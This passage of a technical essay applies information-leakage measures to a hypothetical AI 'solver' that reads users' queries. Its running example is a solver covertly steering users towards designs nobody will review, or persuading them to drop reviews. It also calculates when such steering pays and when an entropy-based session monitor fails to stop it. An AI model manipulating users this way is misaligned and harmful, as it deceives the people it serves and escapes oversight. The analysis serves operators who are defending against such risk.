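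| What the solver wants | Before the query | After format A | After format B | Leakage, A | Leakage, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the answer to the purpose | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Steer unreviewed designs, penalty 0.2 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Steer unreviewed designs, penalty 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.007 |
| Place a component in reviewed products, penalty 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

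Each format is worth more to the solver for some aim, so neither is more informative than the other about all three purposes in Blackwell's sense. An operator worried about the hidden component would have to weigh that risk against the better answers. Subtracting 0.16 from 0.21 would not settle the choice, because one unit of help may not matter as much as one unit of harm.

In the table, help and harm are the aims of different solvers, but one solver could have both. Suppose it can either fit an answer to the user's purpose or steer the user, but not both at once. It gains 1 from a good fit and G from successful steering, and loses 0.2 if steering fails. After a detailed query in format A, its best helpful answer contributes 0.18 to its expected payoff, and steering contributes 0.09G − 0.066, so it will steer only if G exceeds about 2.7. After a detailed query in format B, the figures are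 0.27 and 0.05G − 0.066, so G would have to exceed about 6.7.

The threshold for steering is higher in Format B for two reasons. A detailed query there is weaker evidence that nobody will review the design. It also makes a helpful answer more likely to succeed, so the solver gives up more by steering. This protection depends on the solver caring about being helpful. A solver that didn't care about this would face the original threshold of 1/6.

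### The objection that the payoffs are invented

Nobody has measured what an AI system would gain by steering a design, so an analyst who reports a leakage of 0.024 may seem to be guessing. Raiffa and Schlaifer respond to a similar complaint about utilities in general by arguing that people who refuse to put numbers on their preferences still have to decide, and do so more arbitrarily. Their example is the "superstitious awe" with which statisticians treat .05 and .95. They add that in most applied problems a responsible decision maker's preferences rest on a good deal of objective evidence.

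That defence only partly applies here, because Raiffa and Schlaifer have in mind people who state their own preferences, whereas an operator has to guess the solver's. But the standard measures also depend on an assumed aim, and the invented payoffs at least concern the harm the operator is worried about.

The analyst can also report the threshold and the range of payoffs over which a conclusion holds, instead of relying on one set of figures. The analyst can calculate the threshold from *opportunity losses*, which measure how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. Raiffa and Schlaifer point out that these are often easier to estimate than total payoffs. A shop may not know its full profit on an order, because overheads are hard to assign, but it can still estimate what it loses by stocking too much or too little. For the steering solver, the threshold depends only on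 the ratio between two losses: 1 for missing an unreviewed design, and 0.2 for steering when someone checks the result or nobody builds it.

The operator could then report that format A gives the solver a reason to act on the query if the loss from failed steering is between 1.8% and 27.3% of the gain from success, and that format B does so only if it is between 8.8% and 15.2%. Anyone who disagrees with the 0.2 can check their own figure against these ranges.

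For every payoff in this family, the three purposes reduce to two states if the solver cares only about whether a design goes ahead without review. Blackwell found that experiments on two states can be compared by their two kinds of error. For example, the solver might treat a detailed query as a sign that nobody will review the design.

| Error | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a design built without review | 10% | 50% |
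| Wrongly flags one of the other purposes | 36.7% | 36.7% |

The false alarms are equally common, but the solver misses far fewer unreviewed designs in format A. It could also reproduce format B from format A by relabelling the queries at random, so that 72.5% of the bare ones and 47.5% of the detailed ones counted as bare. Then 50% of unreviewed designs and 63.3% of the rest would count as bare, as in format B. A solver that sees format A can do this relabelling, so it never does worse than one that sees format B. With this mix of users, format A therefore leaks at least as much as format B for any solver whose payoff depends only on whether a design was reviewed, whatever payoffs the analyst assigns.

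A range of payoffs does not help if the analyst has left out an action. Raiffa and Schlaifer say that every analysis starts with an intuitive choice of the acts worth considering, and that choice may be the weakest step in analysing a solver. The analyst also cannot always tell what a fact will be worth later. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which may be fairly harmless to reveal today but could become sensitive if researchers link it to a disease.

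### The objection that a payoff says nothing about the means

The steering table would also fit a solver that wanted to protect its users. Suppose the solver chooses between urging the user to have the design checked and answering without a warning. The warning has a gain of 1 if nobody would otherwise review the design, and −0.2 if someone would, because it is then a nuisance. The threshold is again 1/6, and the leakage is again 0.024 in format A and 0 in format B. Format A therefore helps both a manipulative solver and a conscientious one find people who build without review, and an operator who switched to format B to prevent the steering would also lose the targeted warnings.

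We therefore have to use a definition, not the payoffs, to decide whether steering counts as manipulation. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns about manipulation but does not define it.

A definition could count steering as manipulative if the solver hides its preference for one design, or if the user ends up with a worse design than a straight answer would have given them. These criteria disagree about a solver that quietly steers a user towards a safer design, because it hides its preference but does no harm. They may also disagree about one that openly argues for a bad design.

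Another test is whether the steering would still work if the user knew about it. In the running example, a user who learned of the solver's preference might ask an engineer to look at the design. If every user did this, the solver would lose 0.2 by steering, whatever the purpose, and no query could make steering worthwhile. The solver's whole gain would then depend on concealment. Persuasion experiments could measure how many users would react this way.

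Once the analyst has chosen a definition, they can build it into the gain function through the list of actions. Suppose the solver can also openly recommend its preferred design and explain why, and that doing so is worth 0.05 to it on average for every purpose.

| Action | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer covertly | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
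| Recommend openly | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Answer straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the query, the solver's best choice is an open recommendation, with an expected gain of 0.05. Covert steering is better only if the probability of no review exceeds 0.208, and after a detailed query in format A it is just above that. The solver then expects 0.029 from recommending openly after bare queries and 0.024 from steering covertly after detailed ones, so the total is 0.053 and the leakage is 0.003. Without the open option, the leakage was 0.024.

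The analyst can then delete every row that is manipulative under the chosen definition and recalculate the leakage. Without covert steering, an open recommendation is best for every query, so the leakage is zero and all of the 0.003 comes from covert steering. If the definition covered only harmful influence, and the preferred design was as good as any other, the covert steering row would stay in and the 0.003 would not count as a gain from manipulation.

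## When the solver is wrong about the user or can change what the user wants

The steering calculations assume that the solver has the right probabilities, that its gain is a fair guide to the user's loss, and that the user's purpose stays the same across queries. Any of these could be false for a real solver. Security researchers have relaxed all three assumptions, but with people guessing passwords and hidden locations in mind, not AI systems.

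### What a single session reveals

So far, leakage has been an average over all the queries users might send, which suits an operator choosing a query format in advance. An operator who watches a live session and can cut it off needs to know how much this particular user has revealed. Soares and colleagues call this *dynamic leakage* and show that the obvious way to calculate it can give the wrong answer.

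They take an example from an earlier paper by Bielova. A secret is 00, 10 or 11, with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. A program prints "a" if the secret is 00 and "b" otherwise. Suppose it prints "b". The observer's entropy was about 0.67 bits before the run. Afterwards two values are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. Subtracting gives

0.67 − 1 = −0.33 bits

By this calculation the observer has lost information, even though they now know the secret's first digit for certain. The average leakage over both outputs is still positive, about 0.54 bits, because "a" is much more common and leaks 0.67 bits.

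Soares and colleagues trace the problem to the calculation's use of the observer's probabilities both as the *belief* that guides the observer's choice and as the *baseline* that determines how well the choice is expected to turn out. Before the run, the observer favoured 00 and expected to do well. The output shows that 00 was never possible in this run, so the earlier expectation is the wrong standard.

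Their remedy is easiest to follow with two colluding observers. Bob has not seen the output and picks the action that looks best to him. Alice has seen it, and works out what Bob's action and her own would each earn, using her better-informed probabilities for both. The leakage is the difference. If V(p‖q) is the expected payoff, under baseline p, of the action that is best under belief q, then

leakage in one run = V(posterior‖posterior) − V(posterior‖prior)

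If several actions are equally good under the belief, the observer picks one at random. The result can't be negative, because no action does better than Alice's under her own probabilities. Averaged over all outputs, it equals ordinary additive leakage.

Under the logarithmic score, Bob forecasts 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, with 1/16 on each of the two remaining secrets, so he scores −4. Alice gives each of those secrets 1/2 and scores −1, so the leakage is 3 bits. In general, this version of the measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the posterior p from the prior q, which is the sum of p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

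The correction could matter a lot to an operator who monitors a solver. Suppose a monitor stops a session once it has leaked 1 bit, and a user of format A sends three detailed queries about one project, where their wording depends only on the purpose.

| Detailed queries so far | Probability of no review | Fall in entropy since the start | Corrected leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.214 | −0.235 bits | 0.117 bits |
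| 2 | 0.386 | −0.269 bits | 0.527 bits |
| 3 | 0.576 | −0.063 bits | 1.164 bits |

After three queries, the solver assigns a probability above one half to nobody checking the design. A monitor that subtracts entropies would still show a negative value and let the session continue, while a monitor using the corrected measure would stop it.

The same correction applies when the solver acts. If the solver loses only 0.1 when steering fails, it steers everyone unless a query gives it a reason not to. Subtracting the prior g-vulnerability from the posterior one gives a leakage of −0.01 for a bare query and 0.126 for a detailed one. But only the bare query changes what the solver does, by preventing an attempt with an expected payoff of −0.081. The corrected leakage is therefore 0.081 for the bare query and 0 for the detailed one. Both methods average 0.047 over all queries, as before, but the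 correction assigns the leakage to sessions with bare queries instead of detailed ones.

*Quantifying Dynamic Leakage* (2019) and *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) avoid negative values more simply. One measure they propose is the self-information of the output, log₂(1/p(y)), which is larger for rarer outputs. In Bielova's example, "b" has a probability of 1/8, so its self-information is also 3 bits. This measure would work less well for a solver, because people with the same purpose word their queries differently. If every user tossed a coin to choose between a bare and a detailed query, each query would score 1 bit even though it revealed nothing about the user.

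### Solvers that draw the wrong conclusion

The distinction between belief and reality goes back to Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, who introduced it in 2005 and developed it in a longer paper in 2009. They use the actual secret as the baseline, so leakage is positive if the output moves the observer's belief towards the truth and negative if it moves the belief away. For one output this comes to

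log₂(probability of the true secret afterwards ÷ its probability before)

A detailed query in format A gives 1.10 bits if the user will build without review, 0.25 if engineers will review the product, and −0.49 if the user is a student. The student's figure is negative because the query's thoroughness alone misled the solver. Weighting these figures by the solver's probabilities after the query gives 0.117, the first corrected figure in the table above.

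Soares and colleagues show that this measure is a special case of theirs. An operator would have trouble using it in a live session because it requires knowing the user's true purpose. It is more useful after the session, or in a test where the operator wrote the queries.

A negative figure here is valid. Soares and colleagues give the example of a doctor who is 90% sure of one disease and divides the rest equally between two others. A test for the first disease, with a 1% error rate, comes back negative. The doctor now gives that disease a probability of only 1/12 and sensibly switches to one of the others. If the result was a false negative, the switch turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, and the leakage for a single guess is −1. The doctor could not have known this, and by their own probabilities, switching raised their chance of being right by 3/8.

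The same distinction complicates any attempt to protect users by scrambling their queries. In another of the paper's examples, a company adds random noise to a yes-or-no answer about a disease, then adds a second layer because the first seems too weak. On average, the second layer makes the answer harder to guess. But if the true answer is no and the first layer flips it to yes, the second may flip it back, so an observer who would have guessed wrong will guess correctly. An operator who rewrites queries before the solver sees them could likewise protect users overall but expose a few of them.

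These results concern observers who start from the same prior. The guarantee that a run's leakage is never negative holds when the baseline is the observer's own posterior, but it can fail when the baseline comes from someone who knows more, such as an analyst who knows which disease the patient has. A solver could also be wrong about its users. In format B, a solver with the correct prior and a penalty of 0.2 never steers, so the leakage is zero. If it instead believes that 15% of users build without review (the true figure is 10%) and that 55% have classroom exercises, then after a detailed query its probability of no review is 0.1875. It steers because this is above the threshold of 1/6.

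Under the true probabilities, this earns 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.33 = −0.016 per query, so the solver would have done better not to read the query. But it has still steered the 5% of users who sent a detailed query and have nobody to check the result. An operator who calculated leakage with the correct prior would have called format B safe. A cautious operator could repeat the calculation for every prior the solver might plausibly hold, and look at what the solver does as well as what it earns.

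### The solver's gain and the user's loss

In that example the solver and its users both lose. This cannot happen if one side's gain is the other's loss, as researchers in quantitative information flow usually assume without saying so. Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues encountered this problem in *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets*, in an example about police looking for a drug dealer's stash.

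The stash is in one of eight places and moves at random every four time steps. The police can watch one place at a time, losing c each time they do, and can raid whenever they like. They gain 1 for finding the stash and lose 1 for raiding the wrong place. If c is small enough to make watching worthwhile, their best plan is to keep watching until they see the stash and then raid. This takes seven attempts on average, so with unlimited time their expected gain approaches 1 − 7c. When c is 0.14, the police will almost certainly find the stash, but their expected gain is only 0.02. The high value of c makes the search barely worthwhile for the police without helping the dealer, so the small gain doesn't show that the stash is safe.

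*Adversary Gain vs. Defender Loss in Quantified Information Flow* (Mardziel, Alvim and Hicks, 2014) extends the framework to defenders whose goals can differ from the opposite of the adversary's. For a solver, the extension adds a second table, ℓ(w, x), which gives the user's loss when the solver takes action w and the user's purpose is x. The gain function still predicts which action the solver will take after each query. The user's expected loss is the sum of p(x, y) ℓ(w, x) over all purposes x and queries y, where w is the action the solver takes after y.

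Suppose a user loses 5 when a steered design goes unreviewed, and nothing otherwise. In format A with a penalty of 0.2, the solver steers after detailed queries, which affects 9% of users. The expected loss to the user is 0.09 × 5 = 0.45 per query, while the solver gains 0.024. If the user lost 500 instead, the expected loss would be 45, but the leakage would still be 0.024.

| Solver's penalty if steering fails | Leakage, A | Leakage, B | Users' loss if the solver reads nothing | Users' loss, A | Users' loss, B |
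|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a penalty of 0.10, reading the query benefits both the solver and its users, because the solver stops steering people who would have caught it, along with a few who would not. Format B halves the users' loss. At a penalty of 0.20, reading the query in format A causes all of the users' loss. So harm can fall or rise when leakage is positive, and the largest loss in the table can occur when leakage is zero.

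A loss table also shows an ambiguity that the gain function hides. With a penalty of exactly 1/9, a solver that has read nothing has an expected payoff of zero whether it steers everyone or nobody, but the users lose 0.50 if it steers everyone and nothing if it steers nobody. *Modeling, Quantifying, and Limiting Adversary Knowledge* (Mardziel, 2015) calculates the defender's worst-case and best-case losses, as well as the loss when the adversary acts optimally. The worst case is useful when the analyst has little confidence in the gain function. In the running example, though, it can't help the operator choose between formats, because a solver that steers everyone regardless of its own payoff does the same damage in both.

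Somebody also has to estimate the figures in the second table. These should be easier to defend than the solver's payoffs, since engineers and insurers already estimate what a faulty design costs. But the expected loss still depends on predicting the solver's choices, so a mistake in the gain function carries over to it. For example, if the analyst assumes a penalty of 0.20 and the true penalty is 0.30, the analyst will calculate a loss of 0.45 in format A when the true loss is zero.

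### One act of influence

A solver may do more than find users who have no reviewer, since it could talk some of them out of having one. This seems to break the model, because the purpose is supposed to be a fixed secret that the solver tries to learn. A single act of influence fits all the same. The analyst keeps x as the user's purpose when the query arrives, and lets g(w, x) be the solver's average payoff over the purposes the user might have afterwards:

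g(w, x) = Σ over x′ of T(x′ | x, w) u(w, x′)

Here T(x′ | x, w) is the probability that action w changes purpose x into x′, and u is the payoff after the change.

Suppose the solver can steer the user and also remark that a calculation this routine hardly needs a review. One in five of the users who planned a review drops it, and everyone else carries on as before. With the usual penalty of 0.2, the payoff for a product that engineers were going to review is

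0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.04

| Action | If classroom exercise | If product under review | If built without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure and steer | −0.2 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Answer straight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the query, reassuring and steering the user has an expected payoff of −0.008, so the solver does not act. After a detailed query, it acts in both formats. This new action raises the leakage from 0.024 to 0.060 in format A and from 0 to 0.049 in format B. Format B was safe only because its detailed queries come mostly from people with a reviewer, and the new action works on those people. If more than about 28% of them dropped the review, format B would leak more than format A.

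Leakage still measures only what the solver gains by reading queries. If 30% dropped the review, the solver could expect a gain of 0.028 by reassuring and steering every user without reading any queries. No choice of format would remove that gain, because it doesn't depend on knowing anything about individual users.

Changing what users want also makes their loss harder to define. In format A, the solver steers 12% of users, including 9% who never planned a review and 3% who dropped one on its advice. If a design causes each of them a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.60. But users in the 3% who have come to think that reviews are a waste of time might say they got what they wanted, and leaving that group out brings the loss back to 0.45. The mathematics works with either figure. Using the purpose a user had before the solver intervened seems safer, since otherwise the solver could reduce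 the measured harm by being more persuasive. However, this also counts every change of mind against the solver, even one that followed from good advice.

### Influence over many queries

The method stops working once the solver answers, sees how the user responds, and answers again, because the chance of each later query then depends on what the solver has said as well as on the purpose. Each thing the solver might have said therefore gives a different channel. Suppose the solver makes its reassuring remark in reply to a first query in format A and waits for a second. For a user who started out with a product under review, the chance that the second query is detailed is 0.50 after a plain answer. After the remark, one in five of these users has no reviewer and so has a 0.9 chance of writing a detailed query, which raises the overall chance to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58.

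The meaning of the queries also changes. Two detailed queries normally bring the probability of no review to 0.386, but they bring it to 0.486 if the solver made the remark between them, partly because the remark itself makes no review more likely. A solver that steers only after the second query can expect 0.055 from a plain first answer and 0.085 from a reassuring one.

The *Dynamic Secrets* paper by Mardziel and colleagues covers this two-query case. In their model, each time step has a secret, an input from the adversary and an output. A rule generates the next secret from the history so far, which may include the adversary's inputs. Their example is a password policy that bans the ten most common failed guesses, so guessers influence which passwords users choose next. The adversary can keep watching or commit to an attack, and working backwards from the best attack at the last step gives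 the best plan. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* uses a similar backward calculation for adaptive observers with a limited number of steps.

An adversary who can choose when to attack never does worse with more time, even if the secret keeps changing. In a version of the stash example with no costs, police who have ruled out three of the eight places by step 3 have a 1/5 chance of success if they raid immediately. They do better to wait until step 5, even though the stash moves at step 4 and everything they have learned becomes useless. One new observation gives them a 1/8 chance of seeing the stash and a 1/7 chance of guessing correctly if they don't, so their overall chance is 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4. A solver that works with the same user for months could similarly wait for a project that nobody is checking.

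Frequent change can even help the adversary. In another experiment, 24 gangs each own one floor in all five buildings of a city, and each moves its stash between buildings in its own fixed order. The police can sometimes see which building the stash is in, but never which floor. If the stash stayed put, they would have only a 1 in 24 chance of picking the floor, however long they watched. Because the order identifies the gang and therefore the floor, the police learn from each move, and faster moves lead to earlier discovery. Users' purposes may also change in patterns. If people who end up building without review tend to work through a run of exercises and then suddenly ask for material costs, a solver could learn more from the changes than from any one query.

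The model allows one attack, which ends the run. Mardziel and colleagues leave attacks mixed with ordinary inputs to future work, but that mixture may be the normal case for a solver. Each answer can help the user, steer them, change what they want and draw out more information, and the solver collects a payoff every time. Decision theorists would call this a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which an agent repeatedly acts on a hidden state that its actions can change. The analyst could still measure leakage as how much better the best plan that reads the queries does than the best plan that ignores them. But the result would depend on everything the solver can say as well as on the format, so an operator could no longer judge the format by itself.

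Users might change their behaviour too. People who suspect that a solver treats detailed queries differently may start to leave details out, and the solver may learn to expect this. In a conference talk, *Models and Games for Quantifying Vulnerability of Secret Information* (2015), Mardziel observed that most work in the field considers only passive defenders. To include all of these effects, an analyst would need something like the 20% figure for every kind of answer and every kind of user, and would have to get those figures from experiments on people.

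## Whether the solver's aim must be known in advance

The leakage figures for formats A and B depend on an assumption about the solver's aim. Format A looks harmless if the solver only aims to name the user's purpose, but not if it aims to steer designs that nobody will review. An operator who assumes the wrong aim may therefore choose the wrong format.

Some researchers would write a gain function for each plausible aim and compare the results, as a decision theorist would. Others think that nobody can list everything a capable adversary might want or do, so the measure should cover every aim at once. In the textbook chapter *Capacity*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) note that defenders generally can't be sure which priors and gain functions a channel will face, and suggest asking how bad the leakage could be.

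### The case for covering every aim

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, argue that a measure should assume as little as possible about the adversary, because a guarantee is void if any of its assumptions is false. One of their examples is Secure Shell, a program for logging in to remote computers, which sends a packet after each keystroke. An eavesdropper who times the packets learns the user's typing rhythm, which matters only because it is related to the password. That relationship is too complicated for the designer to write down, so the designer has to protect the timings without knowing exactly what someone could infer from them.

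A solver is probably a harder case than a password thief, whose aims other people can imagine having, because a capable solver might have aims that never occur to its operator. It might also care about facts that are missing from the operator's list of purposes, such as whether the user works alone. A query that reveals something about the user's purpose also reveals something about whether they work alone, because a student and a product engineer differ in how likely they are to do so.

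Issa and colleagues cover such facts by letting the adversary guess any *randomized function* of the secret, meaning anything whose probability depends on the secret. *Maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can raise the chance of guessing such a fact correctly. Although there are infinitely many such facts, maximal leakage can be computed by adding up the largest entry in each column of the channel and taking the logarithm of the sum.

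| Largest entry in the channel's column | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Detailed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Maximal leakage | 0.678 bits | 0.848 bits |

Reading one query in format A multiplies the solver's chance of correctly guessing any fact about the user by at most 1.6, provided the query reveals that fact only through the purpose.

Security researchers had already found the same quantity in a different way. *Min-capacity* is the largest min-entropy leakage a channel can have under any prior, and a channel always reaches it when the secrets are equally likely. With three equally likely purposes, the chance of guessing the purpose correctly in one try in format A rises from 1/3 to 1.6/3.

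Issa and colleagues also show that the value stays the same if the adversary chooses which fact to guess after seeing the output, or gets several guesses. An adversary who needs only a close guess never does better. Zarrabian and Sadeghi conclude that guessing randomized functions adds no risk beyond what min-capacity covers.

Shannon leakage can't provide this kind of guarantee. It is never larger than maximal leakage, but it can be smaller by any factor. Suppose a secret has two equally likely values, and the output matches it 51% of the time. The maximal leakage is 0.029 bits, and the Shannon leakage is about a hundredth of that. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) switches from mutual information to maximal leakage for a related reason. Its mutual information bound on what a generative model's output leaks about a message does not directly apply to models that take prompts.

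### A bound for every gain function

The 2012 paper that introduced gain functions proved in a few lines that min-capacity is also an upper bound on g-leakage, for every prior and every gain function without negative payoffs. Alvim and colleagues later called this result the Miracle Theorem.

Write C(x, y) for the probability of query y when the purpose is x, and M(y) for the largest entry in column y. The posterior g-vulnerability is

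V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y (the largest value, over all w, of Σₓ p(x) C(x, y) g(w, x))

Now replace every C(x, y) with M(y). No entry exceeds the maximum of its column, so if the payoffs are never negative, this can only raise the total. M(y) is the same for every purpose and every action, so it can move to the front:

V_g(X|Y) ≤ Σ_y M(y) × (the largest value, over all w, of Σₓ p(x) g(w, x)) = (Σ_y M(y)) × V_g(X)

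Dividing by V_g(X) and taking the logarithm gives the theorem. The proof doesn't use the list of actions, which can be infinite. An operator who relies on the bound can therefore skip choosing which actions to consider, which was perhaps the weakest step in analysing a solver by its payoffs.

For any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability, Alvim and colleagues found a gain function that reaches the bound. A correct guess earns the reciprocal of the secret's prior probability, scaled so that the least likely secret earns 1, and a wrong guess earns nothing. In the running example, a correct guess earns 1/6 for a classroom exercise, 1/3 for a product under review and 1 for an unreviewed design.

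| Guess | Expected payoff before | A, "bare" | A, "detailed" | B, "bare" | B, "detailed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom exercise | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Product that engineers will review | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Design built without review | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The payoffs cancel out the prior, so all three guesses start with a value of 0.10. After a query, the values of the best guesses add up to 0.16 in format A and 0.18 in format B, which are 1.6 and 1.8 times the starting value.

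The payoffs in the earlier cancer test followed the same rule. The column maxima of that test are 0.90 and 0.93, which sum to 1.83, so the log₂ 1.83, or 0.87 bits, that it leaked was the most it could leak under any non-negative payoffs.

Issa and colleagues' proof suggests a practical meaning for the gain function that reaches the maximum, although they complain that it has none. The proof splits each secret into pieces that are all equally likely, which in the running example means six pieces for exercises, three for reviewed products and one for unreviewed designs. These pieces could represent ten users who send equal numbers of queries, each always for the same purpose. A solver trying to identify which user sent a query starts with a 0.10 chance of guessing correctly, and reaches 0.16 in format A and 0.18 in format B. An operator should take the aim of identifying users seriously.

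*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) combines randomized functions of the secret with a different kind of payoff. The adversary spreads probability over the possible answers, and its gain g(t) depends only on the probability t that it gave to the true one. *Maximal g-leakage* is the largest logarithmic increase in expected gain over all randomized functions of the secret. For any non-negative g, it never exceeds maximal leakage. The two are equal if g(0) = 0 and g is a concave curve with a finite, positive slope at zero, such as 1 − (1 − t)². The curve's exact shape makes no difference because the adversary can aim at a fact with so many possible values that every t is tiny, and the curve is almost a straight line near zero.

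### Unknown users, repeated queries and later discoveries

The prior affects the bound only by determining which secrets are possible. An operator therefore doesn't have to recalculate the bound when the mix of users changes, as long as there are still some users of each kind.

Maximal leakage also gives a limit for repeated queries, which min-entropy leakage does not. Issa and colleagues prove that if outputs are independent given the secret, their joint maximal leakage is at most the sum of their separate leakages. Two queries in format A can therefore multiply the solver's expected payoff by at most 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, though the exact maximum is 1.80.

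An operator can bound the solver's gain even without knowing how users write. Maximal leakage is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, which here are the users' queries, so a form that allows only two different queries can at most double the solver's payoff. The bound is too loose to help with free text, where the number of possible queries is enormous.

Alvim and colleagues extend the bound to correlations that somebody might discover later. In an example they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, an observer knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. Statistics about Lithuanian women then reveal his height, although he isn't in the data. The capacity of the channel that releases the statistics limits this leakage, whatever the correlation.

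This guarantee for "every aim" covers only facts that a query reveals through the secret the operator chose to analyse, which here is the user's purpose. Suppose inexperienced users write longer queries than experienced users with the same purpose. The length then reveals experience directly, and the figures of 1.6 and 1.8 don't limit what the solver learns about it, because they come from a table of purposes. To limit that, the operator would have to include experience in the secret and measure a larger channel.

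The channel may also be difficult to measure. Issa and colleagues find that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest secret. A solver's operator may worry most about the rare purposes.

### What the bound does not limit

The theorem limits how much the solver's payoff can grow, but the final payoff also depends on the starting level, which, as Issa and colleagues point out, the designer does not control. A solver that begins with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a fact will still have less than a two-in-a-million chance after reading a query in format B. But if a solver begins with a 0.60 chance of naming the purpose, the upper limit is 0.96 in format A and 1.08 in format B, and the second limit is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the penalty for failed steering is only 0.01, the solver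 steers every user without reading anything, so even a format with a min-capacity of zero would not protect them.

The theorem does not hold when payoffs can be negative. When a wrong guess had a payoff of -1 and declining had a payoff of 0, format B raised the solver's expected payoff from 0.20 to 0.62, a factor of 3.1, which is well above the theorem's limit of 1.8. For the steering solver with a penalty of 0.2, the starting payoff is zero, so the factor is undefined. The operator can fix this by adding 0.2 to every payoff, which makes the worst payoff 0 and the starting payoff 0.2. The theorem then limits the payoff after a query to 0.32 in format A and 0.36 in format B, so the additive leakage is at most 0.12 and 0.16 respectively. The actual leakage is 0.024 in format A and 0 in format B.

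Additive leakage has no general limit, because doubling the payoffs doubles it. Alvim and colleagues therefore consider only gain functions in which the payoffs of any one action differ by at most 1 between secrets. With that restriction, the largest additive leakage for a given prior is the average distance between the prior and the posteriors. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, so

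largest additive leakage = Σ_y p(y) × ½ Σₓ |p(x|y) − p(x)|

This *additive capacity* is 0.144 for format A and 0.336 for format B. In both formats, a solver reaches it by betting on whether anyone will build the design, at odds that are fair under the prior. Steering payoffs range from −0.2 to 1, a span of 1.2, so the limits for the steering solver are 1.2 times as high.

Unlike the multiplicative bound, this one depends heavily on the prior. For the cancer test, it is 0.0132 when one person in 125 has the disease and 0.415 when half do. Alvim and colleagues suggest reading the gain function behind it as a choice of whether to treat a patient, where the best plan is to treat exactly those who test positive. With more than two secrets, the prior that maximizes additive leakage can be hard to find. Even for a single compulsory guess, deciding whether the additive leakage can exceed a given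 threshold under some prior is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for large channels.

Issa and colleagues provide a simpler limit on how much the chance of guessing a fact correctly can rise. If the column maxima add up to S, the chance can rise by at most 1 − 1/S, whatever the prior. That limit is 0.375 for format A and 0.444 for format B.

These bounds all average over the possible queries. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that an average can seriously underestimate the risk from a rare but revealing output. It uses *pointwise maximal leakage*, which takes the worst non-negative gain function for each output separately. In format A, a bare query can multiply the solver's expected payoff by at most 1.21, and a detailed one by at most 2.14. The average of these two factors, weighted by how often each query arrives,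 is 1.6. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) uses the same measure because maximizing over gain functions covers a broad class of adversaries' objectives.

An operator who is also unsure of the prior can take the worst case over all priors. Zarrabian and Sadeghi explain that the result is the measure behind *local differential privacy*, a widely used privacy standard. This measure is the largest ratio between two entries in the same column, which is 7 for format A and 9 for format B.

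### When the bound picks the wrong format

A lower bound does not make a format safer for every aim. In the earlier database of 1,000 ten-bit passwords, suppose one user's password is worth 1 to the observer and every other password is worth only 0.01. One program prints the password of a random user, and another always prints nine of the ten bits of the valuable password.

| | Prints a random user's password | Prints nine bits of the valuable password |
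|---|---|---|
| Min-capacity | 10 bits | 9 bits |
| Expected payoff before | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |
| Expected payoff afterwards | 0.011 | 0.5 |
| Leakage for this aim | 3.5 bits | 9 bits |

The first program is worse by min-capacity, but the second is worth about 45 times as much to this observer, because the first nearly always prints a password that the observer hardly cares about.

The same thing happens in the running example. The bound is 1.8 for format B and 1.6 for format A, although with a penalty of 0.2, steering benefits the solver only under format A. Format B's bound is higher mainly because a detailed query is strong evidence that the user has a product under review, which doesn't help the steering solver. The bound would still be 1.8 if only one user in a million had such a product, but it would fall to 1.4, below format A's, if nobody did.

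An operator who chose the format whose bound was lower would therefore get format A, the same result as counting bits. A ranking that holds for every aim requires Blackwell's stronger condition, which neither format satisfies.

### Using both

The bound is most useful when it is small. If the column maxima of a format added up to 1.02, no solver with non-negative payoffs could improve its expected payoff by more than 2%, and there would usually be little reason to debate its aim. The bound also suits an operator who must make a guarantee before knowing who the users are or which solver will read their queries.

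Specific gain functions are more useful when every available format leaks a fair amount, as in the running example, and the operator has to choose between them. An operator can't tell from the bound which leak matters, and one who treats all leaks alike might give up useful information to guard against an aim that no solver has.

The two approaches are compatible, because one estimates leakage for a particular aim and the other bounds it across aims. If payoffs are non-negative, the multiplicative leakage for any aim is at most the min-capacity. An operator can use plausible aims to choose a format, then use the bound to see how large the multiplicative leakage could be for an aim missing from the list.

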